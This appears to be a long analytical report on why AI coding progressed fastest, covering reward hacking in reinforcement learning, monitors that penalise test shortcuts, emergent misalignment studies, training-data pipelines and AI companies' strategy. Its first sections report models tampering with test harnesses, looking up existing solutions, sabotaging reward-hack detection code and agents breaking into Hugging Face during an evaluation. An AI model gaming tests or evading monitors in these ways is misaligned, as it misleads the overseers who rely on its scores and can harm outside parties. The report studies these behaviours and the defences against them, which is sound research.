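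This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If the model had written a wrong formula that happened to match both prices, that would have been an ordinary mistake. In training, GRPO gives the hack the same advantage as a real solution, so the model becomes more likely to hack again. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies this behavior in a small test environment, attributes it to imperfect scores and the incentives they create. Reward hacking can appear even when the model hasn't planned to deceive anyone.

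The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that checking code is now harder for coding agents than writing it. It gives two reasons. First, people can't write down everything they want, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see a program that violates it. Second, training pushes a model towards whatever the check rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake, so a check that works for a weak model may stop working as the model improves.

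The paper compares checks on how easily they run at scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they resist exploitation. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture little of the intent. A language model acting as judge is also easy to run at scale and captures more of the intent, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. When the team used such a judge for web pages, the model learned to write longer and longer code because length raised the score. Human experts capture intent well and are hard to exploit, but there aren't enough of them to grade millions of attempts.

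After removing the known leaks from its training environments, the team checked attempts by one of its models for shortcuts. In about 8% of attempts, the model tampered with the program that runs the tests, and these attempts passed less often than average (41% against 60%). In about 4%, it found and used an existing solution, and these attempts passed 72% of the time. Training will therefore tend to strengthen the habit of using existing solutions.

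To counter this, the team added a monitor that reads the whole record of an attempt, including its commands and network accesses, and lowers the reward when it finds a known kind of shortcut. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent looked for new kinds of shortcut, which the team added to the monitor's list. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The ordinary test score in the table includes both these passes and the clean ones.

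| Benchmark | All passes, without monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, without monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

On all three benchmarks, the model passed the tests less often with the monitor than without it. Anyone who saw only the first pair of columns would have chosen the model without the monitor, which cheated on more than half of its successes on SWE-bench Verified.

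The fall to 0.56% may overstate the improvement, because the team counted shortcuts with the same monitor it had used in training. A model trained against a monitor may stop taking shortcuts, or it may find some that the monitor misses, and either would lower the number. The rise in clean passes is also partly a change of habit, since the unmonitored model could probably have solved for itself some of the tasks whose answers it looked up.

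These results are good evidence that developers have to keep improving their checks as models improve. They are weaker evidence that checking code is now harder than writing it, because they don't compare the effort each takes. But if the Qwen Team is right that coding is moving in that direction, it will gradually lose some of the advantage it has under Wei's verifier's law and become more like drafting contracts, where producing a plausible answer is easier than checking it.

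### Scoring patches without running them

One possible improvement is to train a model to recognize good attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a scorer that reads everything an agent did on a task and then answers YES or NO to whether it solved the problem. The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

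Because *r* can take any value between 0 and 1, the scorer can give different scores to eight attempts that all fail the tests. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the model would learn nothing from those attempts. The scorer also doesn't need a container or test suite to score an attempt.

Using SWE-RM to pick the best of 32 attempts raised one Qwen coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger one's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Using it in reinforcement learning improved results by three percentage points over training with test results alone.

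The risk appeared in an early experiment with two other scorers that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When Shum and colleagues used them as training rewards, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. Picking the best attempt only requires ranking a good one first, but training uses the score of every attempt. A scorer that often gives failed attempts high scores will therefore reinforce the wrong behavior, even if the attempt it ranks first is usually correct.

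Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measurements. The first is how often the scorer gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. In one of their comparisons, the best version did so about 80% of the time. The second is calibration, meaning that attempts with a score of 0.9 should succeed about 90% of the time. The scorer that worked well in training was about three times better calibrated than the one that failed.

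SWE-RM does little about the qualities that tests miss. Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by running tests and evaluated it on a benchmark that also runs tests. A scorer trained this way learns to predict whether a patch will pass, so it would probably give the shop's catch-all repair a high score.

### How narrow coding training affects general conduct

Two lines of experiments suggest that the damage can spread beyond bad code. In work first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including praise for the idea of wiping out humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. Researchers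 call this spread from a narrow task to broader harmful behavior *emergent misalignment*.

In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code, but its general behavior didn't get worse. The spread of bad behavior beyond code therefore seems to depend on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training in good behavior.

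The 20% figure is fragile. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that such rates depend on the few questions asked, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer harmful. They tested eight open models and 13 training sets on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination. Comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no spread, so the effect is real. But two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. Training on bad advice in fields other than code also produces the effect.

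Many developers train models on tests that can be exploited. Anthropic studied the effects of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers taught a model about some ways of cheating on coding tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning in real environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere. It reasoned about harmful goals, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

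As a remedy, the researchers added a sentence to the training instructions saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but the spread to other conduct fell by 75–90%. This method, *inoculation prompting*, resembles the security-class control. If the instructions allow the cheat, the model isn't disobeying anyone by using it, so training is less likely to strengthen a general disposition to disobey.

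Anthropic chose environments it knew to be exploitable and told the model about the exploits, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Researchers outside Anthropic have now run replications. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution would fail. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompting, the cheating models scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Inoculation is promising, but developers can't yet assume that it will work on a new model.

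Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a respectable way to find weaknesses in tests. The model came to endorse this view, even in debates designed to shake it. But its stated opinion of reward hacking was a poor predictor of how reward hacking would affect it. After it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

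### Misconduct outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their apparent interest in the scorer is what one would expect from systems that had spent much of their training being scored, and this time a company outside the evaluation was harmed. These findings don't establish that reward hacking in training caused the attack.

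Anyone who uses coding as a leading indicator therefore needs to assess agents' test scores and their conduct separately. Test scores can overstate engineering skill, and the Qwen Team's results show that the scores can even rank a model that cheats above one that doesn't. Coding agents' conduct gives an earlier warning than conduct in most other AI work could, because coding agents train against automatic scores on a huge scale and every command they run can leave a record.

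## Public code and its history as training data

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's ability to make a repair only if the model already produces that repair some of the time. Models gain this initial ability mostly through pretraining, and programmers have published an unusually large and well-organized record of their work that can be used as training data.

### What programmers publish

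Most programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that also stores earlier versions of its files. Each recorded change is a commit, with an author, a date and a short message. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, users report bugs and request features as issues. Reviewers there comment on proposed changes, called pull requests, before someone merges them into the main code. Tests and documentation usually sit in the same repository. On question sites such as Stack Overflow, programmers post error messages, and other users answer them and vote on the answers.

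Software Heritage, a nonprofit that tries to archive all public source code, held 28 billion files in March 2026 (Software Heritage, 2026). Its activity report for 2025 counts 27 billion unique files from 421 million projects. Software Heritage's *A new era of software engineering, cybersecurity, & AI*, written when the archive was slightly smaller, counts more than five billion distinct commits. Zacchiroli (2026) puts the archive at about two petabytes after compression, with a graph of about 50 billion nodes that records how files, folders and commits are connected.

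AI developers train on selections from this material. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented an open collection built on the archive. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that the collection covers more than 600 programming languages and includes issues, pull requests and documentation. It gives the collection's size as 67.5 terabytes and about 900 billion tokens, the word fragments a model reads. A token of code is typically three or four characters, so 900 billion tokens would fill only about 3 terabytes. The rest is presumably duplicates and files the builders filtered out.

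GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), measures a year's activity rather than the accumulated stock. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) gives the main figures for the year to September 2026: 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests, both more than triple the totals from two years earlier. Both figures include private repositories. Public repositories received 2.5 billion contributions, a category that also includes issues, reviews and comments.

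### From a pull request to a training environment

In the online shop's repaired code, the averaging function starts by checking for an empty list. A model that reads the finished file can learn that such functions often start this way. The project's history also contains the report that product pages were crashing, the code as it stood that morning, the lines the programmer changed, and the test she added so that the bug wouldn't come back. Programmers produced these records for their own purposes, but together they supply a problem statement, a starting state, a solution and a check, which is nearly everything a training environment needs.

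*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline for converting such records. Suppose the shop's software is open source. The pipeline first confirms that the pull request names the issue it resolves, adds or changes tests, and belongs to a project with a permissive licence. It then splits the change by file name, so that files with "test" in their names become the hidden tests and the others become the reference solution.

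Next, a coding agent tries to get the old code running. It explores the repository, installs the required libraries, reads the errors and retries, taking about 25 turns per repository on average. The pipeline reuses the resulting setup instructions for other pull requests from the same project.

The pipeline then runs the full test suite twice, first with the new tests but without the fix, and then with both. The test that loads a product without reviews must fail the first time and pass the second. If it passed both times, a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. The pipeline also discards a task if its results vary across three repetitions, or if any of three language models rates its issue text as too vague.

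A correct repair may still fail a hidden test, for instance because the test calls a function named `average_or_none` that does not appear in the issue. The pipeline therefore lists the names and inputs that the tests require, so that a developer can add them to the task.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
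| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| From a suitable repository | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Runs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 is kept. More than nine-tenths of the pull requests with tests drop out because they have no linked issue. Another large loss comes from projects that the agent can't get running, partly because Badertdinov and colleagues gave it only one attempt per repository to save money. In a trial on 103 tasks, the success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 63% with ten.

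To use the unlinked pull requests, the team had a model write the missing problem statements, which added more than 120,000 tasks. These tasks are less reliable. In a sample of 509, 23% of the statements revealed implementation details and 2.4% gave away the solution. The team did not train a model on either collection, so it has no results on whether training on them improves coding ability.

### Making tasks that nobody recorded

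Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite order in *SWE-smith*. They first got one recent version of a project running, then broke it in hundreds of ways. Some bugs came from a language model, some from mechanical edits such as deleting a condition, and some from undoing an old pull request. They kept a bug only if it made a previously passing test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

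A bug that breaks a test isn't necessarily good training data. A model asked to insert a bug broke a test in 56% of its attempts. When asked only to rewrite a function from its description, it broke a test by mistake 35% of the time. The accidental bugs seem to have been more useful, since a small model trained on repairs of them reached 8.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 5.7% for one trained on repairs of the deliberate bugs. Training on undone pull requests gave 9.2% and on mechanical edits 8.6%, which is no real difference given margins of error of almost two points.

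For their main result, Yang and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 6.8% to 40.2% by training it on 5,016 successful repairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself scored 58.2% with the same agent software, so the gain depends on the stronger model it learned to imitate as well as on the tasks.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a larger gain from tasks based on real repositories, from 22.0% to 64.0% on the same benchmark with a different starting model. It also finds that, under the same training method, the 50,000 tasks in an older dataset, SWE-smith, did slightly worse than the roughly 2,400 real ones in another, SWE-Gym. It concludes that real data is inherently more effective. One comparison is weak evidence for that, because SWE-smith's bugs are small, with a median of five edited lines, which could also explain the result.

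CodeMidas, the September 2026 pipeline from Ye and colleagues, makes the distinction between real and synthetic tasks less clear. It needs only source code, not an issue, commit or existing test. An agent finds a working feature, runs it to record how it behaves, writes a description and tests, and removes the core of the implementation. The model being trained must rebuild the feature. The starting code must fail the tests in two fresh containers, and the original code must pass them in four. Another agent then searches the environment for leftover copies of the deleted code that a model could use to cheat.

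The result was 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages. The median reference solution is 142 lines, compared with 34 in SWE-rebench V2. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO and tested it on outside benchmarks, which included these:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, repairing reported issues | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench, programs rebuilt well enough to pass at least 95% of their tests | 4.5% | 21.5% |
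| Terminal-Bench v2.1, tasks at a command line | 63.7% | 72.2% |

Training on a random thousand of the tasks raised the DeepSWE score to 17.6%, about two-thirds of the full gain. Training on three thousand raised it to 19.1%, so additional tasks still helped, but by less per task than the first thousand.

History was valuable because people had already described the problem and written the test. If agents can do both reliably, a developer can also make tasks from code whose history is missing or useless, which would weaken the case that history is worth more than finished files.

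### Why synthetic code is safer than synthetic prose

A model trained on another model's writing also learns that model's errors unless someone removes them. When the writing is code, a computer can remove many of them. The SWE-smith pipeline discarded about half of its candidate bugs because they broke no test. Claude then made 17,906 repair attempts, of which 36% succeeded, and only those could enter the training set.

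If a model wrote 17,906 legal memos with the same success rate, lawyers would have to read them all to find the roughly 11,500 bad ones.

Running the code lets some wrong patches through, and it doesn't ensure that the training examples are varied. Yang and colleagues found that including many solutions to the same easy tasks made the trained model worse, so they kept at most three per task.

### Is it the data or the feedback?

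Abundant public code and automatic checks are rival explanations for AI's early success at programming, and they lead to different forecasts. If the code mattered most, AI should next do well in fields with large public archives. If the checks mattered most, it should do well wherever a computer can score the work, even if the archive is small.

Comparing programming languages can partly separate the effect of public code from the effect of being able to run code, because some languages have much more public code than others but all of them can be run. Badertdinov and colleagues gave seven models 60 tasks in each of five languages. Every task had tests, so the availability of tests could not explain any large differences between languages.

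| Share of attempts that passed | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Go | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 24.0% | 23.7% | 21.1% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best overall | 36.1% | 26.7% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

Python has far more public code than Scala, and the models did much better in it, as the data explanation predicts. Go doesn't fit that explanation, because the models did worse in Go than in Rust even though Go supplied more of the tasks in the whole dataset, about a fifth. The Go tasks may have been harder, or their tests may have depended more on unstated names. With 60 tasks per language, gaps of several points could also be due to chance. The comparison supports some role for data but doesn't show how large that role is.

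Developers' use of AI gives a hint in the other direction. @IT reports that GitHub detects AI involvement in about 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but only 21–34% in Java, C# and C++. Java and C++ have decades of public code. Rust is much younger, but its strict compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs. However, people who choose newer languages may also be quicker to adopt AI, and Python has a high share without a strict compiler.

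*The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) makes the strongest argument for feedback. Production engineering is the work of keeping large online systems running. Suppose an online shop has to reorganize its database while customers are placing orders. Engineers spend hours deciding when to move each part, watching for trouble and sometimes stopping. A step that is safe on a quiet morning may be disastrous during a partial outage, and the engineers can't undo its effects on customers and try again.

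Beckett accepts that public data on this work is scarce but thinks the scarcity partly results from the missing feedback. Nobody assembles a large collection of good decisions, because there is no easy way to label them as good. Even with plenty of examples, reinforcement learning would have no automatic score to use. His example is the 2017 failure of Amazon's S3 storage service, in which an operator mistyped one input to an established command and removed far more servers than intended. Recovery took hours. Nobody could have predicted the damage from the command alone, because it depended on what those servers were supporting.

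The profession's public record is also much harder to turn into training tasks:

| What a training task needs | Open-source programming | Production engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Issues and documentation | Written procedures, mostly internal, that assume the reader knows the system |
| Starting state | The code before the change | Live traffic, half-finished changes and recent human decisions, with no complete record |
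| Solution | The merged change | Configuration files, which leave out much of the timing and judgement |
| Check | Tests anyone can run | Dashboards for one system, and reports on single incidents |

Some companies publish detailed incident reports, but a prose report can't be run to check a new attempt. Companies also have reasons to keep such records private, since attackers and competitors could use them.

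Production engineering lacks both data and feedback, so its slow progress alone can't show which matters more. But Beckett says that AI tools have arrived first in the parts of the job where a computer can check the results, such as capacity forecasting, database query optimization and configuration checking. This suggests that feedback matters more. Ordinary prose is further evidence, because it is even more abundant than code, but according to the Interconnects essay of September 2025, chat quality had levelled off while coding kept improving.

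Public code and feedback probably matter at different stages of training. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that human data lets a model succeed often enough to earn some reward, after which reinforcement learning can use computing power to improve its skill. On this account, public code gave models their initial coding ability, and feedback explains much of coding's later lead over other fields. A field with a large archive but no way to check a model's output should therefore get a fluent assistant sooner than a reliable one.

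### Gaps in the public record

According to GitHub's 2025 figures, reported in @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは*, 63% of repositories were public, but private ones received 81.5% of contributions. Much of the code that companies run their businesses on is private, so training data drawn from public projects may underrepresent the conventions and old systems that a model has to work with inside a company.

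Even public projects record little of the reasoning behind their design. The shop's page template displays "No reviews yet", but there may be no file explaining that the owner decided against showing zero stars because they would put off buyers. A model can learn the choice from the repository, but not the reasons for it. Only about 63% of GitHub's public repositories even had a README, the file that explains what a project is for.

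Licences restrict the supply further. Anyone can read public code, but its owner may limit how others copy it, so Badertdinov and colleagues kept only projects with permissive licences. Even permissive licences usually require credit to the author, which a model may omit when it reproduces memorized code. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* studied such memorization in StarCoder2, whose open training data lets researchers compare the model's output with the original code.

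The supply of human-written history is also finite, and AI now writes a growing share of new public code. Agents opened more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026). These figures cover all of GitHub, not just public repositories, so they don't show how much public code is AI-written.

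In September, developers merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. That is mildly reassuring, but people may merge their own agents' work without reading it closely. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026) reports that in February GitHub complained of a flood of poor AI contributions to open-source projects and compared it to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. Tests will remove some of the bad code before future models train on it, but not duplicated functions or fixes that hide errors, so those models could learn these habits from current ones.

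Erdil and two colleagues argued in May 2025 that rich training environments had replaced code as the scarce input. They compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Environments at the time offered few tools and little chance to work with other people. Developers also had no good way to grade whether an agent understood a vague customer, wrote maintainable code or avoided early decisions that would constrain the project later. All three founded Mechanize, which sells such environments, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

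Later work supports them in part. CodeMidas improved a capable model with only a few thousand well-checked tasks. But simple repair tasks no longer look scarce. Badertdinov and colleagues spent about $1,900 on the model that set up their repositories and used about 26,400 hours of computing to build and check the tasks. Their pipeline still excludes systems that need several services or an outside database. No pipeline described here includes a customer who changes her mind halfway through, and none checks whether the code is still easy to modify a year later.

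## Why AI companies concentrated on coding, 2023 to 2026

Automatic checks and public code made programming a good subject for training, but companies still had to choose to pay for training environments, computing power and staff. Forecasters need to know how much of coding's lead comes from that choice, because a company can decide to spend as much on accounting next year as it spent on code this year, but spending more can't remove the long wait for drug trial results.

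### From one use among several to the main product

AI help with programming is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned plain-language descriptions into code. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) notes that Codex powered the original GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. In late 2022 ChatGPT added another way of working, in which the programmer described a problem, copied the answer into her editor and ran the code herself.

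In 2023, coding was still one of several uses for chatbots. When Anthropic released Claude that March, it offered the model for writing, summarizing, answering questions and coding, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Its early partners included the note-taking app Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

Start-ups began selling coding agents in 2024. Cognition announced Devin that March and called it an AI software engineer. Anthropic had no agent of its own yet, but it claims that developers worldwide had preferred its Sonnet models since June 2024.

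On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding tool that programmers run from the command line, as a limited preview. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the announcement, is unusually explicit for an AI company about where it had shifted its effort. Anthropic had optimized the new model "somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for the tasks that businesses bring to language models.

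On 16 May 2025, OpenAI reused the name Codex for a new cloud-based agent that works on many tasks in parallel (OpenAI, *Introducing Codex*, 2025). The agent ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model specialized for software engineering. OpenAI trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to write pull requests in a style people like and to keep running tests until they passed (OpenAI, 2025). McKay's *Meet Codex* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted at the launch that software engineering would look fundamentally different by the end of the year.

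Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public the same month. In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with an emphasis on coding. In November, Google released Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents.

Of the two leaders, Anthropic had committed more fully to coding. Interconnects judged in September 2025 that Anthropic had already "fully committed to code", while OpenAI had to support ChatGPT, which was approaching a billion users. On this account, OpenAI designed GPT-5 mainly to serve those users affordably, and made GPT-5-Codex as a separate model because coding agents needed different behavior. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* similarly reports that Anthropic passed up image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools. EMARKETER estimates that 80% of Anthropic's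 business comes from enterprise clients, and expects 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. ZDNet Korea interpreted OpenAI's launch as an attempt to win back business customers from Anthropic. It also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invited executives of large companies to a private dinner in January and pitched Codex to them himself.

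AI companies then began to compete over ownership of the tools as well. In June, BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*, a summary of press reports, described OpenAI as shifting its focus to Codex and mentioned that Elon Musk might acquire Cursor. Musk's company SpaceX later bought Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. Cursor had an alternative in Composer 2, which it had trained from an open model.

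By then Anthropic was extending its coding agent to other work. In January 2026 it released a preview of Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to office tasks, and in September it began merging Cowork with its chatbot. On 26 October it described both steps to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

### What coding products earn

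The clearest revenue figure for a coding product comes from Anthropic itself. When it announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion, that this had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that businesses accounted for over half of it. Trade press coverage, including Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*, repeats Anthropic's numbers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

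Run-rate revenue is a projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026), so a run-rate of $2.5 billion means roughly $210 million in one month. A fast-growing company's run-rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's total run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

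Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue in February. The total had risen by about $5 billion since the end of December, and Claude Code must have accounted for at least $1.25 billion of the increase, or about a quarter. Coding's full share was probably larger, because the Claude Code figure excludes what companies such as Cursor pay to use Anthropic's models in their own coding tools.

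Business users who don't write code spend an average of under $75 a month on Claude, or less than $900 a year, according to Anthropic's October filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a customer would need more than 110 such users to spend $100,000 a year, yet 11,900 customers spend more than that. This suggests that programmers, or the software they build on Claude, account for much of the spending. A direct comparison would need the average for users who write code.

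Spending is also an imperfect measure of value, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. A coding agent that reads a large code base and works through fifty steps uses far more text than a model writing a polite email, whether or not the result is worth more.

### Why coding suited these companies

#### Customers who can judge the product

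A company that buys a coding agent can find out within days whether it works, while buyers of a contract-drafting tool have no such quick test. If an online shop uses a coding agent, the owner can see whether the product page loads, and her programmer can run the project's tests.

Anthropic's launch announcement in February 2025 cited customers of this kind. Cursor had tried the new model on real coding tasks, Cognition had compared it with others at planning changes, and the design company Canva had found that it made far fewer errors. Anthropic chose which opinions to publish, so they are poor evidence of how good the model was, but they show that its customers were already running their own comparisons. Such customers will pay for an improvement they can measure and leave when a rival does better. The Interconnects essay describes programmers who keep two agents open and switch to the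 other when one gets stuck, even though a plan for Anthropic's best model cost at least $100 a month at the time, compared with $20 for Codex.

Anthropic's stated reason was to train for the work businesses actually do. It didn't mention that customers can check code, so this report infers that part of the explanation from how customers buy.

#### Staff who are expert users

Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, in an experimental division of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that engineers across the company took it up, until the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny, "are you forcing engineers to use this?" By the time of the public preview, Anthropic called the tool indispensable to its own team, especially for debugging and for reorganizing large amounts of code.

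An engineer who finds a fault in their own coding tool in the morning can describe it precisely and perhaps fix it by the afternoon, while a company building a tool for lawyers has to hire lawyers or wait for customers to complain. This advantage seems to have mattered. Interconnects found Claude Code much better than Cursor's agent, and Cursor's agent much better than Copilot, even when all three ran the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It credited the difference to Anthropic's in-house experience getting the most out of its models.

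But engineers at an AI company are unusual users because they know how a model tends to behave and can step in when it goes wrong. A tool that suits them may still confuse someone who maintains an online shop's website two days a week.

#### Usage that improves the next model

Anthropic gave this reason openly in February 2025, when it wrote that its goal for Claude Code was to understand how developers use Claude for coding "to inform future model improvements".

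A coding agent's records can contain the request, the edits, the test results and what the programmer did next. Suppose the agent makes the shop's page display "No reviews yet", and the owner changes it to "Be the first to review this". No test covered the wording, so her correction adds information about quality that an automatic check would have missed. With thousands of such corrections, an AI company would know which kinds of task its model should practise next, even if it never trained directly on customers' code. Anthropic's sentence could refer to choosing tasks this way or to training directly on the code.

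Cursor may have been worth buying partly for its access to such records. A company that only supplies the model sees the model's inputs and outputs, but the owner of the editor can also see which changes are still in the code days later.

#### The hope of speeding up AI research

Anthropic also sells the tools it uses to build its own models. It told users of the 2025 preview that they would get "the same powerful tools we use to build and improve Claude". In 2026 it wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work.

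Anthropic's filing presents the same development as a risk to investors. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research may make its models advance faster than its safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core business plan is for AI systems to build their own successors. By his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. "Core business plan" is his description as a commentator on AI risk, but the warning shows that Anthropic at least expects the effect to matter.

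This motive could keep coding ahead for longer than the other three. If accountants start to pay more for AI than programmers do, a company that cares only about sales will move its staff to accounting, but one that expects better coding agents to help it build every later model will still have a reason to invest in them.

#### Reasons given after the fact

Most of these statements date from after coding had started to make money, when companies had an incentive to present their success as planned. The February 2025 announcement is the best evidence of Anthropic's earlier thinking. It mentions the business tasks, the enthusiastic staff and the wish to learn from developers, but it doesn't name faster AI research as a goal of the product. Cherny's story also suggests that Anthropic's leaders didn't plan Claude Code as the company's next big product. The training was more deliberate. Anthropic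 was already adjusting its models towards practical work when it released the tool, and Daily Sabah attributes its rise to an early focus on training them for coding.

### Did the effort create the lead?

If AI companies put much more effort into coding than into bookkeeping or law, some of coding's lead comes from that effort, and a similar effort could advance the other fields. Effort seems to make a large difference. The Interconnects comparison of three agents used the same model in each, so the differences between them came from the surrounding software. The same essay reports a large, immediate improvement from switching Codex to the specialized GPT-5-Codex model. These are one user's impressions, but they agree with Cursor's large gain on its own test from further training.

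AI companies may have concentrated on coding because the returns there were already visible. Claude started out as a general assistant, and its customers could have paid for summaries instead. Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code without pressure from management, and nine months after its general release, its run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion. If so, managers were responding to evidence that coding was unusually easy to improve, and the spending adds little to that evidence.

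This reply explains 2025 better than it explains the years before. Earlier effort had helped to produce the returns that managers saw in 2025, because they came from models that Anthropic had already trained with coding in mind. Success then attracted more users to learn from and brought in revenue that paid for more training. A small early advantage in a field can grow into a large lead this way, so the size of the lead overstates how much easier the field was at the start.

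Comparing total progress in two fields doesn't show whether one was easier to improve or just received more investment. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training for coding and $10 million on training for bookkeeping, and success rates rise by 30 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Bookkeeping gained more per million dollars (0.5 points, against 0.3 for coding), but that doesn't mean it is easier to improve, because the first few million dollars usually produce the largest gains. The right comparison is with what coding gained from its own first $10 million. If that was also 5 points, the extra spending explains the gap between the two fields, whereas 15 points would mean coding was easier to improve.

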